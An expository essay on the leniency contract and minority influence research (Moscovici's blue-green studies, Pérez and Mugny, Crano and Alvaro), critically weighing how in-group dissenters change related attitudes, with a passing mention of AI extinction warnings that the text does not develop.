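# The leniency contract: how in-group minorities change related attitudes, and what this implies for AI risk warnings

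## What minority influence is and the puzzle of indirect change

Minority influence is the process by which a person or small group with an uncommon view changes the thinking of a larger group. Social psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, mostly in experiments where a few people contradict many. The leniency contract, a model that the social psychologist William Crano and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, concerns dissenters who belong to the group they disagree with. According to the model, the other members hear the dissenter out and decline to agree, but may still change their views on related questions that the dissenter never raised. Some machine learning researchers now warn the public that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. If the model applies to them, their warnings might change people's views on related questions even if they don't change beliefs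 about extinction.

Suppose nearly everyone in a primary school's parents' association thinks children should have homework every night. One father, who has had children at the school for years, keeps saying at meetings that homework should be abolished. The parents who favour homework are the majority, since they hold the position that prevails in the group, and the father is a minority of one. He is an in-group minority because the others count him as one of themselves. A campaigner from another city who gave the same speech would be an out-group minority.

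The parents' attitude toward homework is the focal attitude, the one the father is explicitly trying to change. Their attitude toward weekly spelling tests, which he has never mentioned, is a related attitude because it is probably connected to their views on homework. He has direct influence if some parents come to agree with him about homework, and indirect influence if they keep defending homework but become less supportive of spelling tests.

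Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, hold that the majority always defines the in-group. A minority can be inside or outside that group, but by their definition there can be no "out-group majority". They also complain that much of the early research treated "minority" and "out-group" as synonyms, which makes it hard to tell whether an audience resisted a speaker for being in the minority or for belonging to the out-group.

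### Moscovici's conversion theory

The classic experiments on social pressure studied the influence of majorities. In the 1950s Solomon Asch put single participants among confederates (people who pose as participants but follow the experimenter's script), who gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Some participants went along. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, thought this tradition could explain how groups stay the same but not much about how they change. According to *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), he started by asking how, in science, a person with no authority or credibility sometimes convinces everyone else.

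His answer, conversion theory, is that majorities and minorities both create conflict, but people resolve the two conflicts differently. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence V*, set out the steps. Someone who finds that most of the group disagrees with them tends to worry about why they don't see what the others see. They compare their answer with the group's and pay little attention to the issue itself. The resulting agreement is public and fades once the others have gone, because the person's own view hasn't changed.

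When a minority disagrees, the person first assumes that the dissenters are wrong. But if the dissenters keep to their position, and nobody can easily attribute their answer to poor eyesight or bad faith, the person begins to check the claim against the thing itself, a step Moscovici called validation. Agreeing openly would make the person a deviant too, so their public answer does not change. But because they have made some effort to see what the minority saw, they may judge differently later, when alone, perhaps without noticing the change. In this account, the minority's influence depends largely on consistency, since a minority that wavers gives nobody a reason to look again.

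The theory therefore predicts that a majority produces compliance, which is public agreement with no private change, whereas a consistent minority produces conversion, which is private or indirect change with little public agreement.

### The blue-green experiments

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux ran the first of these experiments in 1969, using slides that were plainly blue and varied only in brightness. Six people first took a colour test together, so everyone knew that all six had normal vision. Two of the six were confederates. They called every slide green in one condition, and two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue in another. In the control group, all six were real participants and answered privately.

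Afterwards each participant took a second test alone, naming colours that changed in small steps from clear blue to clear green. The experimenters wanted to know where each person would start saying "green".

Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, extended the design to majorities. They kept the groups of two confederates and four participants and added groups with the numbers reversed, so that four confederates faced two participants. Butera and colleagues give the results of both experiments:

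| Condition | "Green" answers, 1969 | "Green" answers, 1976 | Shift on the later colour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent minority | 8.42% | 10.07% | Yes, in both |
| Inconsistent minority | 1.25% | 0.75% | No |
| Consistent majority | not in the design | 40.16% | No |
| Inconsistent majority | not in the design | 12.07% | No |
| Control | 0.25% | 1.22% | (baseline) |

These percentages count answers, and the 1969 effect looks larger when one counts people instead. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, reports that 32% of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once, compared with 8% of those who faced the wavering pair.

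The last column, which shows the private test, matters most for conversion theory. In the 1976 study, the unanimous majority drew four times as many "green" answers as the consistent minority, but participants who had faced that majority then named colours in private much as the control group did. Only participants who had faced a consistent minority placed the border between blue and green differently. Moscovici and Personnaz add that in the 1969 study, participants who had never said "green" in front of the group were more likely to shift on the private test than those who had, which fits the theory even better.

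Moscovici and Personnaz doubted that these experiments could show whether anyone's perception had really changed, because people who repeatedly hear the odd answer "green" may simply become readier to use the word. So they measured afterimages, for which the participants had no word ready. People who stare at a blue slide and then look at a white screen see a yellow-orange afterimage. After a green slide, the afterimage is closer to red-purple. The 46 students in their first experiment did not know this. Ten formed a control group, who answered privately throughout and learned nothing about earlier participants. Each of the other 36 sat with one confederate who called a blue slide green on every trial, and the experimenter told them either that 81.8% of earlier participants agreed with the confederate or that 18.2% did.

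Hardly anyone said "green" aloud in either condition. But in the minority condition, the reported afterimages shifted towards red-purple, and they shifted a little further once the confederate had left the room. They did not shift this way in the majority condition. The two researchers called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and the replications that Butera and colleagues describe justified their caution. Doms and Van Avermaet found the afterimage shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later noticed that the original "blue" slide let through a good deal of green light, so anyone who stared at it harder, for whatever reason, might report the afterimage of a greener slide. When he used a purer blue, the afterimages shifted the other way.

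Closer attention to the slide explains all of this without any conversion, so the afterimage studies give poor support to the idea that a minority changes what people see. The 1976 colour test does separate minorities from majorities, but it is still open to the objection about words that Moscovici raised against his own work. Studies of opinions give more support to the general pattern. A meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues found that minorities tend to have more private and indirect influence than public influence, but it did not confirm the claim that majorities win only public agreement.

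### From colours to opinions

Even if the results about slides were perfect, it would be hard, as Alvaro and Crano point out, to generalize from disputes about blue and green to disputes about issues such as segregation. Calling a slide green takes one word, whereas arguing for a change in the law takes reasons that the audience has to think about.

The move to opinions also changed what researchers meant by "indirect". Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, list three ways experimenters had looked for a minority's hidden effect. They compared people's private answers with their public ones, measured again later when the dissenter was no longer on people's minds, or looked for change on questions the dissenter did not address. Older papers call any of these "indirect influence", and the label also covers Moscovici and Personnaz's afterimages. The leniency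 contract uses the term only in the third sense.

In an early study of influence in roughly that third sense, Aebischer, Hewstone and Henderson told participants in 1984 that a minority preferred hard rock. The participants became more accepting of "contemporary" music, which was close to the minority's taste but not the same. Research on political and moral attitudes followed three years later.

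Pérez and Mugny (1987), in *Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence*, asked 165 Spanish schoolgirls aged 15 to 18 for their opinions on abortion and contraception. Most of the girls disapproved of abortion, as did most people in Spain at the time. They read a message that argued strongly for voluntary abortion and did not mention contraception. Half learned that a minority of women had written it (an in-group source, for girls) and half that a minority of men had (an out-group source). They then read that a majority, also either female or male, opposed five of the message's claims, which made four conditions in all.

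According to Alvaro and Crano's summary of the results, the message about abortion from the female minority, the girls' own group, had no clear effect on what the girls thought about abortion. It did make them more liberal about contraception, which the message didn't mention. The male minority had little influence on either subject.

Alvaro and Crano regard the study as a classic but are open about its weaknesses. It used only minority sources, so it cannot show that a majority arguing for abortion would have had a different effect on views about contraception. It also defined the groups by gender, in a sample made up entirely of girls. The second problem seems more serious, because a girl might well think that a woman knows more than a man about unwanted pregnancy, or has more at stake, and give her arguments more thought for that reason. The design cannot separate this from the effect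 of belonging to the same group.

The retelling also differs from the original on what caused the indirect effect. In their abstract, Pérez and Mugny attribute it to the minority and the majority opposing it belonging to different groups, not to the in-group source. The two sides differed in sex as well as opinion, which they think helped the girls recognise the minority's position as distinct and possibly valid. Their paper is subtitled "When being an outgroup is an advantage". Both accounts can be true if most of the change came from girls who read a female minority's message and then learned that men opposed it, but they point to different causes. Alvaro and Crano's scheme also has no place for a female minority opposed by a male majority, since for them a majority of men could not be an out-group majority. They concede that this makes a formal comparison with their own work difficult.

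The disagreement continued. According to *Social Influence as a function of Numerical Status and Social Belonging*, which sets up a test between two rival theories, *conflict elaboration*, published by Pérez and Mugny in 1993, attributes hidden influence to out-group minorities, while the self-categorization theory of John Turner and colleagues attributes it to in-group minorities. So the 1987 study is good evidence that a minority can change an attitude it never mentioned, but much weaker evidence that the minority has to come from inside the group, which is the claim the leniency contract most depends on.

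### Two findings in search of an explanation

By the mid-1990s, researchers had found two results that ordinary theories of persuasion had not predicted. Alvaro and Crano say that both turned up "irregularly", so neither should be expected every time a dissenter speaks.

One pattern in these experiments is immediate change on a related issue while the focal attitude stays the same. This is puzzling because we would expect a change in the focal attitude to drive the change in the related one, as when a parent whom the father persuades about homework might go on to rethink spelling tests. Butera and colleagues describe a later example, a 2008 experiment by Mucchi-Faina and Pagliaro. University students heard of a minority that wanted to introduce a comprehensive final exam. Some had to write down both good and bad things that might come of a meeting with that minority, and others only good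 things or only bad ones. Those who wrote down both became more favourable than the rest to other ways of making the degree harder, but the groups did not differ on the exam itself.

It is not clear whether only minorities have this effect. Most persuasion research has measured a single attitude at a time, so for decades researchers could not have noticed a majority's message shifting a related opinion. When researchers did check, the results did not always support conversion theory. In four experiments on American military policy that Diane Mackie published in 1987, it was majorities that changed people's answers to both the question under discussion and a related one.

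The other finding is delayed change on the focal issue. People who hear a minority's message don't change their opinion at first, but when asked again later, they have moved towards the minority's position on the same issue. David and Turner reported a pattern of this kind in 1996, according to Butera and colleagues. In-group minorities had more influence in private and after a delay than in public and immediately. In-group majorities showed the reverse, and participants rejected messages from out-groups at both points. The delay is odd because a message would seem most likely to persuade people while they still remember the arguments.

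Eusebio Alvaro, X. Chen and William Crano developed the leniency contract to explain both findings with one mechanism. In 1996, Alvaro and Crano published a first study of what people think in response to minority and majority messages. In *Indirect Minority Influence* (1997), they argued that in-group minorities cause indirect change because they are distinctive, their position is unexpected, and they share an identity with their audience. In 1998, Crano and Alvaro placed the idea within a wider "context/comparison model" of majority and minority influence, and Crano and Chen examined whether the change lasts. Crano restated the whole theory in 2010 as "context/categorization–leniency contract theory".

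Alvaro and Crano acknowledge that their model draws heavily on Mugny's work. Like Mugny, they hold that attitudes are linked to one another and that a message reaches the linked ones only if people think about it. Mugny, and Moscovici before him, thought that conflict with an unyielding minority starts this thinking. Crano's group instead attributes it to leniency, a tacit bargain in which the group listens without attacking and the dissenter accepts that the group will not be persuaded.

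## When an audience gives a dissenter a lenient hearing

Groups extend the leniency contract only to some dissenters. In Crano's model, people who hear an unwelcome opinion first notice who is speaking and what kind of issue it concerns, and their response depends on both. The parents hear the father out because he is one of them and because his opinion on homework doesn't threaten the association's survival. If he were the campaigner from another city, or if he wanted to disband the association, the model would predict that the parents would treat him much more harshly.

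### The context/comparison model

The leniency contract is the part of the wider context/comparison model that deals with minorities. According to Butera and colleagues, the model's predictions depend on how strong the audience's attitude is, which group the source belongs to, and whether the task is subjective or objective. People have little invested in a weak attitude, so they offer little resistance when someone contradicts it. They care about a central, or "vested", attitude and will defend it. The leniency contract concerns central attitudes because people don't need a tacit bargain to protect weak ones.

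The theory's name has changed several times. In 2009, Crano and Viviane Seyranian called it the "context/comparison–leniency contract model", and Crano's 2010 restatement replaced "comparison" with "categorization". Jung and Bramson (2016) use the 2010 name, shortened to CCLC, in *A Recipe for Social Change*, which turns the theory into a computer simulation. Alvaro and Crano went back to "leniency contract" in 2017. These are all versions of one theory, though their wording of the condition about threat differs.

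### Insiders, outsiders and the majority

Members expect to agree with their own group, so the model predicts that on a subject they care about, the majority will win more agreement than any dissenter, especially when the question is one of taste or value. Listeners don't want to identify with an in-group minority, but they don't want to reject fellow members either, and leniency lets them avoid both. People expect outsiders to disagree with them, and may even prefer it, so they can attribute an out-group minority's disagreement to the difference between the groups and think no more about it.

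Alvaro and Crano conclude that out-group minorities generally move the majority less than in-group minorities do. They base this partly on research by Maass and Clark on "double minorities", people who differ from the majority both in opinion and in a social characteristic such as race or sexual orientation.

The same speaker can count as an insider or an outsider, depending on the setting. In an experiment that David and Turner published in 1999, feminists received a message from a more extreme feminist minority. In one condition the researchers drew attention to differences among feminists, which they expected to make the extremists look like outsiders. In the other they drew attention to the difference between feminists and everyone else, so that the extremists would look like insiders. Butera and colleagues report that the message had the typical delayed effect mainly in the condition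 meant to make the extremists look like insiders.

This supports Crano's emphasis on group membership, but it also suggests that a majority can easily avoid the contract by no longer counting the dissenter as a member. Butera and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Wolf, in which consistent dissenters had less influence in cohesive groups, especially when the group could easily reject them. This is surprising, because cohesive groups would seem to have the most reason to avoid conflict with their own members. The finding suggests that cohesion can work against a dissenter, but it isn't a clear counterexample to the contract, which predicts little immediate change on the disputed issue anyway.

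Crano's rule that the majority always defines the in-group makes sense to a typical listener, who shares their group's prevailing view and so belongs to the majority. To that listener, anyone who disagrees is in a minority, whether inside the group or outside it. If every parents' association in the next county opposed homework, the parents in our example would probably still see them as outsiders with a strange opinion.

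In support of this view, Alvaro and Crano cite *Dimensions of Majority and Minority Groups* (Seyranian, Atuel and Crano, 2008), which asked 77 students in Southern California to complete sentences beginning "A majority is" or "A minority is". The researchers had prepared coding categories for in-group or out-group status and for opinions, but dropped both after a first look at the answers. About half the students associated majorities with power at least once, and about a quarter mentioned their size. Many described both kinds of group by social categories such as ethnicity or gender. The study therefore does not show that people think of the majority as their own group, but it is not strong evidence against the idea either, because the students were not asked whose majority they had in mind.

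The typology that Seyranian and colleagues derive from these answers is harder to reconcile with Crano's definition. It classes men as part of a large and powerful "Moral Majority", and women as a large group with little power that people often perceive as a minority. For a woman, then, men are both a majority and an out-group. The typology doesn't directly contradict the leniency contract, because it sorts groups by power and size, while the contract sorts them by opinion. But it makes the male majority that Pérez and Mugny described to their Spanish schoolgirls seem like an ordinary idea.

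That male majority prevents a direct comparison between the two research programmes. Men opposed the message in two of the four conditions of the 1987 experiment, and Crano's terms cannot describe either condition. Under his scheme, the majority opposing a female minority must also be female, so the scheme cannot express the contrast that Pérez and Mugny's explanation depends on. It also excludes the out-group majorities in David and Turner's 1996 study.

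### Questions of taste and questions with an answer

Alvaro and Crano call an issue subjective when it is a matter of taste or opinion, such as whether children deserve free evenings. They call it objective when people can or must reach an objectively valid conclusion, as they can on whether pupils who do homework get better marks. Most research on minorities and attitudes seems to have dealt with subjective issues, which may be part of the reason out-groups have done so badly in it.

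On an objective question, an outsider can offer a judgment that wasn't shaped by the influences insiders share. Suppose all the parents at a school believe that homework has raised marks. They have talked to one another for years, listened to the same head teacher, and would like to think that making their children do the homework was worth it. Another parent who agrees adds little, because the same influences shaped that parent's opinion. A visitor with no connection to the school may also be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

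Alvaro and Crano argue that people who want the right answer may seek out an out-group's judgment because it is free of the in-group's bias. This could reduce the out-group's usual disadvantage or even turn it into an advantage. It works only while the audience treats the question as one of fact, so they advise out-group minorities to stress that it is one and to stop the majority from turning it into a matter of opinion. A parent in the majority might try to turn it into one by replying that it all depends on what you think school is for.

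The argument is plausible, but a minority can also have less influence when a question has a right answer. In 1984, Mugny adapted Asch's line-judging task to measure hidden influence as well as public agreement. In the standard version, the minority had a hidden influence. When Mugny told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority had neither kind of influence, while the majority had both. Participants could now assume that the illusion had fooled the minority. The study didn't test out-groups in particular, but it suggests that an outsider's independence won't help much if the audience can easily explain why the outsider is mistaken.

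Crano's term "objective" also covers two different kinds of task. Pérez and Mugny's conflict elaboration theory separates tasks with an obvious answer from tasks whose correct answer is hard to find. An outsider who disagrees about something obvious will probably just look wrong. When the answer is hard to find, an outsider's disagreement might be worth looking into, so an out-group advantage seems more likely there.

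### The predictions for each kind of audience

Alvaro and Crano apply their account to attitude change, in which people hear a message against a view they already hold. They say the "standard" rules do not apply when people are still forming an attitude. A parent who has just moved from a country without homework may have no opinion on homework to defend, and so no reason to bargain with the father.

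The larger model does make predictions about weak attitudes, the nearest case to having no attitude at all. It predicts that an in-group minority will attract more attention than the majority because it stands out, and that people will think more about its message, particularly on objective questions. Two experiments that Erb and colleagues published in 2002 cast some doubt on this. The experiments measured how carefully people had thought about a message by whether strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. People who already disagreed with the message thought more about it when it came from a minority, as conversion theory would predict, but people with moderate attitudes thought more about it when it came from a majority. A moderate attitude isn't always a weak one, so this doesn't directly refute the model, but it is a reason to be cautious about the weak-attitude rows in the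 table.

The table combines Butera and colleagues' summary of the 1998 model with Alvaro and Crano's 2017 account. "No clear prediction" means that the outcome can't be determined from either source.

| Attitude | Question | Threat to the group | Majority | In-group minority | Out-group minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or still forming | Subjective | No | Less attention than an in-group minority | More attention and thought than a majority | **No clear prediction** |
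| Weak or still forming | Objective | No | Less attention than an in-group minority | The same advantage, but larger | **No clear prediction** |
| Weak or still forming | Either | Yes | **No clear prediction** | **No clear prediction** | **No clear prediction** |
| Established | Subjective | No | Most direct influence | Lenient hearing; indirect influence if the arguments are strong | Dismissal |
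| Established | Objective | No | Direct influence, probably weaker | Lenient hearing; indirect influence probably weaker | Smaller disadvantage, perhaps an advantage |
| Established | Subjective | Yes | Direct influence | No leniency; probably rejection | Dismissal |
| Established | Objective | Yes | **No clear prediction** | **No clear prediction** | **No clear prediction** |

Even some of the filled cells are uncertain. Butera and colleagues say that out-groups will generally have no influence, except perhaps a delayed effect when the audience doesn't dislike them and their message is strong. They do not mention the advantage on objective questions that Alvaro and Crano propose. Alvaro and Crano do not say whether that advantage would apply to the focal attitude, related attitudes or both.

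The bottom row matters in practice, for example when the association's treasurer announces that it has run out of money and must close. She is an insider, her claim threatens the group's existence, and anyone can check it against the accounts. The threat should make the others unwilling to give her a lenient hearing, but they also have an unusually strong reason to find out whether she is right. The model does not indicate which consideration has more influence.

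### Recognising a threat in advance

It isn't clear what counts as a threat to the group. Alvaro and Crano write of threats to a group's integrity or cohesion, which they equate with its existence, and elsewhere they require that the issue not be central to the group. Jung and Bramson require that the message not threaten the group's identity. A message can threaten a group's existence but not its identity, or the reverse. A plan to merge the association with the one at a neighbouring school would end its separate existence without insulting anybody. A speech telling parents that homework harms their children would leave the association intact, but could upset people who see themselves as the parents who take education seriously.

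The condition also means that the leniency contract applies to a fairly narrow range of issues. Listeners must care enough about the attitude to defend it, but the issue must not be central to their group. The range is narrow because people associate many of the opinions they defend hardest with belonging to a group.

Alvaro and Crano's discussion of their 1997 experiment shows how hard the condition can be to apply. University students read a message from fellow students opposing gay people in the military, and the researchers expected leniency because they assumed the issue was not central to the group. Yet their example of what students value about the group is the university's reputation for progressive thought, which such a message seems to challenge. If the students had attacked the source, one could have cited that reputation to explain why.

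The leniency contract becomes very hard to refute if researchers judge threat only after seeing the result. Whenever an in-group minority fails to change related attitudes, they can say that it must have threatened the group. They also can't use hostile replies as the sign of a threat, because the contract is supposed to predict whether people reply with hostility.

Mugny and Pérez's dissociation theory makes the problem worse. They argue that people find an in-group minority more threatening than an out-group one, because anyone who agrees with a disreputable member of their own group risks sharing the bad reputation. Two experiments from Mugny's group fit this account. In the 1983 experiment, an in-group minority had more influence than an out-group minority, but only when the in-group minority had no negative associations. In the 1985 experiment, the in-group minority did have negative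 associations, and the out-group minority had more influence.

Butera and colleagues think both sides can be right, because in-group minorities are more persuasive when agreeing with them poses little threat to a person's identity, and out-group minorities are more persuasive when it poses a lot. They class David and Turner's study of feminists as low threat, and the 1985 study, in which Spanish schoolgirls heard a minority argue for legal abortion, as high threat. This is reasonable, but they classified the studies after the results were known. One could also argue that extreme feminists threaten moderate ones by giving feminism a bad name.

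A defender of Crano can reply that researchers can establish the threat before testing for leniency. Alvaro and Crano's 1997 abstract reports an experiment in which the participants' group was under threat, but the source was a majority, so it doesn't show what happens to an in-group minority. To test that, researchers could ask some members of a group to rate how far various proposals would endanger it or change what it stands for. Other members would then hear an in-group minority argue for a proposal rated either high or low in threat. If leniency did not decline as the rated threat rose, that would be evidence against the model.

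The reply seems right, but it only shows that the condition could be tested. Without such ratings, failing to find indirect influence on a heated issue is weak evidence against the leniency contract, because threat could always explain the result. Failing to find it on an issue that the group's own members consider harmless would be much stronger evidence.

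## How people can listen without arguing back and still not agree

If the father's campaign against homework doesn't threaten the parents' association, the other parents may let him speak, treat him with respect, and not try very hard to refute his arguments or make him look foolish, but they still don't agree with him. This exchange gives the leniency contract its name. In Alvaro and Crano's account, the majority is lenient on the understanding that the minority will not prevail.

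The parents keep their position on homework without silencing or expelling a fellow member, and the father gets a hearing and keeps his place in the group. Alvaro and Crano think the hearing also eases the dissenter's grievance, which helps keep the group stable. But the majority takes a risk, because unanswered arguments may change its members' views on related issues.

Nobody negotiates this contract, and if someone asked the father whether he had accepted that homework would stay, he would probably say no. Alvaro and Crano use "contract" to mean a tacit norm, which they believe all established groups share. They call the agreement to listen "unconscious" but say that both sides recognise the agreement that nothing will change, and these descriptions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps they have in mind a rule like taking turns in conversation, which people follow and notice being broken but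 rarely put into words. Even so, it isn't obvious that the dissenter has to agree to anything. The parents can be lenient as long as they assume that he won't get his way, whatever he expects.

### From surprise to polite refusal

According to the model, the process starts with surprise. The parents don't expect disagreement from someone who has sat through the same meetings for years, so they pay attention to what he says. Alvaro and Crano also mention courtesy, curiosity and the wish to keep the group together as reasons for listening.

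People who hear an unwelcome message can usually protect their attitude by disparaging the speaker (source derogation) or by thinking of objections to the message (counterarguing). The model predicts that the parents will do little of either. Calling the father a bad parent would start a quarrel in a group they want to hold together, and rebutting his case point by point might start one too. Alvaro and Crano summarise the likely reaction as "live and let live".

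The parents also don't agree with him. They care about homework, and the meeting doesn't change their opinion of it. But they have heard and understood several arguments against homework without rebutting them. The model's explanation of indirect influence depends on people both leaving the arguments unanswered and keeping their opinion.

The theory specifies the order of these steps, which is harder to test than the steps themselves. If people fill in a questionnaire after reading a message, researchers can measure how much they objected to it, but can't easily tell whether they were surprised first and lenient as a result.

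### Accepting first and rejecting later

To explain why an argument would have an effect just because nobody answered it, Alvaro and Crano draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who in 1991 contrasted two accounts of how people form beliefs and named them after Descartes and Spinoza. On the Cartesian account, people understand a claim, then assess it, then accept or reject it. On the Spinozan account, as Justin Steinberg describes it in an essay on Spinoza's theory of mind, people at first accept whatever they comprehend, and rejecting it comes later and takes more effort.

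Suppose the father says that children with homework sleep badly. On the Cartesian account, a mother at the meeting can consider this without believing it. On the Spinozan account, she believes it as soon as she understands it, and she continues to believe it if she doesn't make the effort to reject it because she has no wish to argue with him. Alvaro and Crano prefer the Spinozan account because it explains how leniency can change attitudes. Anything that discourages people from reconsidering a message leaves them believing more of it.

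Gilbert's evidence came from experiments in which people had to do two things at once. The philosophy paper *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* recounts that people under this load misremembered false statements as true far more often than true statements as false. In a 1993 experiment, participants read a fictional police report, with some details labelled as false, and recommended a prison sentence. Participants under load still gave shorter sentences when the false details favoured the accused and longer ones when they were incriminating. The false details seem to have served as premises in their reasoning, which is close to what Alvaro and Crano need. Several philosophers, including Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn, have concluded from such findings that the Spinozan account is right.

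A more recent test is less favourable to Gilbert's account. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated one of his best-known experiments, in which people learned the supposed meanings of Hopi words. People who know no Hopi can't judge how likely such statements are, so they have little reason to doubt them. In a preregistered design, Vorms and colleagues added statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible statements, which people seemed to take in as false from the start. Vorms and colleagues also argue that they can rule out the explanations of this result that would fit Gilbert's account.

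This matters for the leniency contract because the audience already disagrees with the dissenter and will find some of what he says implausible. If people mark such claims as false as soon as they hear them, deciding not to argue comes too late to help. But people can find a conclusion implausible and still find the arguments for it plausible. A mother who thinks abolishing homework is absurd may believe that tired children learn less. So if Vorms and colleagues are right, leniency could still work for the arguments that sound reasonable, though they tested memory for single statements, not persuasion.

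A second problem is that Gilbert's participants failed to reject claims because they were distracted, whereas the model's lenient listener is paying close attention and could object but isn't inclined to. A lack of motivation could plausibly have the same effect as a lack of capacity, but experiments on distraction don't show that it does.

The leniency contract could hold even if the Spinozan account is false. It requires only that arguments have more effect when people leave them unanswered than when they find an answer. Someone who holds the Cartesian account can accept this, since a listener may check an argument, find nothing obviously wrong with it, and be too courteous to look further. The evidence against Gilbert therefore does more to weaken Alvaro and Crano's explanation of why leniency should matter than to weaken the prediction that it does.

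### Thinking about a message without objecting to it

Alvaro and Crano (1996), in *Cognitive responses to minority-based or majority-based communications*, studied what people think when a majority, an in-group minority or an out-group minority supports or opposes their attitude. People responded more favourably to in-group minorities and their messages, thought about those messages in more detail and recalled more of them.

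Elaboration is the thinking people do when they connect a message with what they already know. Counterarguing is one kind of elaboration, and we would expect it to be the main kind when a message is unwelcome, but people can also elaborate a good deal without objecting to anything. When the father says that homework ruins family evenings, another parent may remember an argument over fractions last Tuesday, wonder whether the neighbours have the same trouble, and think about what her son would do with a free hour. Mugny and Pérez describe earlier research by Maass and Clark in which people facing a minority looked for new arguments more than for counterarguments.

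The recall result makes it unlikely that people produced few counterarguments because they weren't listening. Inattentive people would have remembered little, but people remembered more of what in-group minorities said. They might have remembered more because they were looking for flaws in the message, but then we would expect their responses to be less favourable, and they were more favourable.

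The experiment doesn't show that leniency was the cause. According to Mugny and Pérez, Nemeth and Mayseless found in 1987 that conflict with a minority can itself help people learn and remember information, so a theory based on conflict would also predict better recall. Another problem is that researchers usually measure thoughts by asking participants to write them down, and a courteous participant may leave out objections she had. This matters because the leniency contract gives no reason why an argument she silently refuted should affect her other attitudes.

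Another explanation comes from the hypothesis behind *Differential processing and attitude change following majority versus minority arguments* (1996), which reports an experiment with 86 high school students. The hypothesis is that majorities prompt convergent thinking, which concentrates on the issue as the message presents it, while minorities prompt divergent thinking, which ranges more widely and might therefore change related attitudes. If that is right, the parents raise few objections because their thoughts have moved from homework to childhood in general, and they would think the same way about a minority they had no wish to be kind to.

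### Conflict and the principle behind a minority's view

Mugny credits conflict with the effects that Crano's group attributes to leniency. Mugny and Pérez take over Moscovici's idea that an unyielding minority sets off validation, but for them validation includes trying to understand why anyone would hold the minority's view, as well as re-examining the disputed object. People work out an "organizing principle", a general idea that would explain the minority's position and also apply to other questions. The father's principle might be that children's evenings belong to them. A parent who works this out may become less keen on spelling tests, which also take up children's evenings, and still think the father is wrong about homework.

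Mugny and Pérez stress that validating a position does not mean approving of it. They think trying to refute a minority may even help it change the majority's attitudes, because a person has to reconstruct a position to show what is wrong with it. They cite a 1944 study by Collier in which American students examined Nazi propaganda with the aim of denying its validity and became less anti-Nazi. The effect of arguing back is perhaps their clearest disagreement with Crano's group, who think it protects the majority's attitudes.

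They also admit that the organizing principle was at first hard to establish. They had found that minorities changed related attitudes and had assumed that people must have inferred a principle, an argument they call "somewhat tautological". So they tried to manipulate the inference directly, using abortion and contraception. They first looked for a principle that people on both sides would associate with support for abortion, by asking 168 teenagers to rate people who were for or against it. Each side thought its own position was more moral, but both rated supporters of abortion as tolerant.

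In a further experiment, participants read a minority's message in favour of abortion, then judged either how tolerant or how moral its five main arguments were. Those who judged tolerance became more favourable to contraception than those who judged morality, but the message tended to influence their views on abortion less. This happened whether the minority was of the participants' own sex or the opposite sex. This is good evidence that drawing attention to a shared principle can increase indirect influence. It is also some evidence against the idea that the minority has to come from the in-group, at least when the experimenter supplies the principle.

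Mugny and Pérez then looked at what predicted each kind of change. Participants' attitudes to abortion depended mainly on their initial position and on how favourably they viewed the source. Their attitudes to contraception depended more on how positively they had judged the arguments for tolerance or morality, and on whether they saw the minority as feminist. The best predictor of indirect change was a favourable response to the content of the message, which Crano's group would also expect. However, goodwill towards the source predicted agreement on the disputed issue and not change on the related one, which seems to count against the leniency contract. The analysis was also a stepwise regression, which selects predictors by how well they fit the data and so can easily pick up chance patterns.

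An experiment that Moscovici, Mugny and Pérez published in the mid-1980s tested the effect of denial more directly. Before reading a minority's case for abortion, some participants saw five arguments, heard that four were unreasonable, and had to write down which four. Four of the five came from the minority's text, and participants rejected 3.59 on average. Others read the text without this exercise. On a questionnaire the same day, those who had rejected arguments were less favourable to both abortion and contraception. Three weeks later they had become more favourable to both, especially contraception.

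The immediate result fits the leniency contract well, because rejecting the message seems to have stopped it from affecting even the related attitude. The later result fits Mugny and Pérez better. But the denial had lowered participants' first answers, so part of the later rise may be this effect wearing off. Consistent with this, when the researchers reminded people of the denial before the second questionnaire and did not have them reread the text, the shift disappeared and attitudes to contraception moved slightly the other way. It is also unclear how much participants counterargued, since they were picking out arguments that an experimenter had already told them were bad.

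### Whether people notice the link between the issues

Alvaro and Crano present awareness as an important difference between their account and Mugny's. In their account, thinking about one issue automatically activates others that a person associates with it. People can't control this and may not know it is happening. They describe Mugny's account as one in which people consciously try to find meaning in the conflict. Crano's group therefore chose pairs of issues that participants did not see as related. They argue that change under these conditions is more likely to come from leniency than from a conscious attempt to resolve a conflict.

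The two accounts are closer than they seem. Mugny and Pérez write that people may infer the organizing principle consciously but "most likely" do so unconsciously, so both accounts can explain why someone might change a related attitude without noticing the connection. They differ in what has to connect the issues. Mugny and Pérez require a principle from which someone could work out the minority's position on the second issue, while Alvaro and Crano require only an association in memory, even if nobody could say what the two issues have in common.

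A good test would therefore use issues that people associate but that no principle connects. The 1997 experiment used gay people in the military and gun control, which don't quite meet this condition. Participants reported no link between the two, but a general preference for conservative policies could connect them without their noticing.

### Why the disputed attitude stays put

The leniency contract's explanation of indirect influence seems to imply direct influence as well. If the parents take in the father's message with little resistance, it should first change their attitude to homework, because that is what the message is about. The Spinozan account strengthens this objection. If people accept whatever they understand unless they make an effort to reject it, parents who make no such effort ought to accept that the school should abolish homework.

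Alvaro and Crano answer that the contract prevents this. Leniency comes with the understanding that the minority won't prevail, so direct change is "forestalled" while the arguments can still affect related attitudes. But refusing a conclusion is also a kind of rejection, and on the Spinozan account rejection takes effort. Alvaro and Crano could reply that rejecting one conclusion takes much less effort than refuting all the arguments for it. The mother only has to remember that she is in favour of homework. This seems right, and people often say that someone has made good points but hasn't changed their mind. But then the strength of her existing attitude may be enough to protect it, and the contract may add little.

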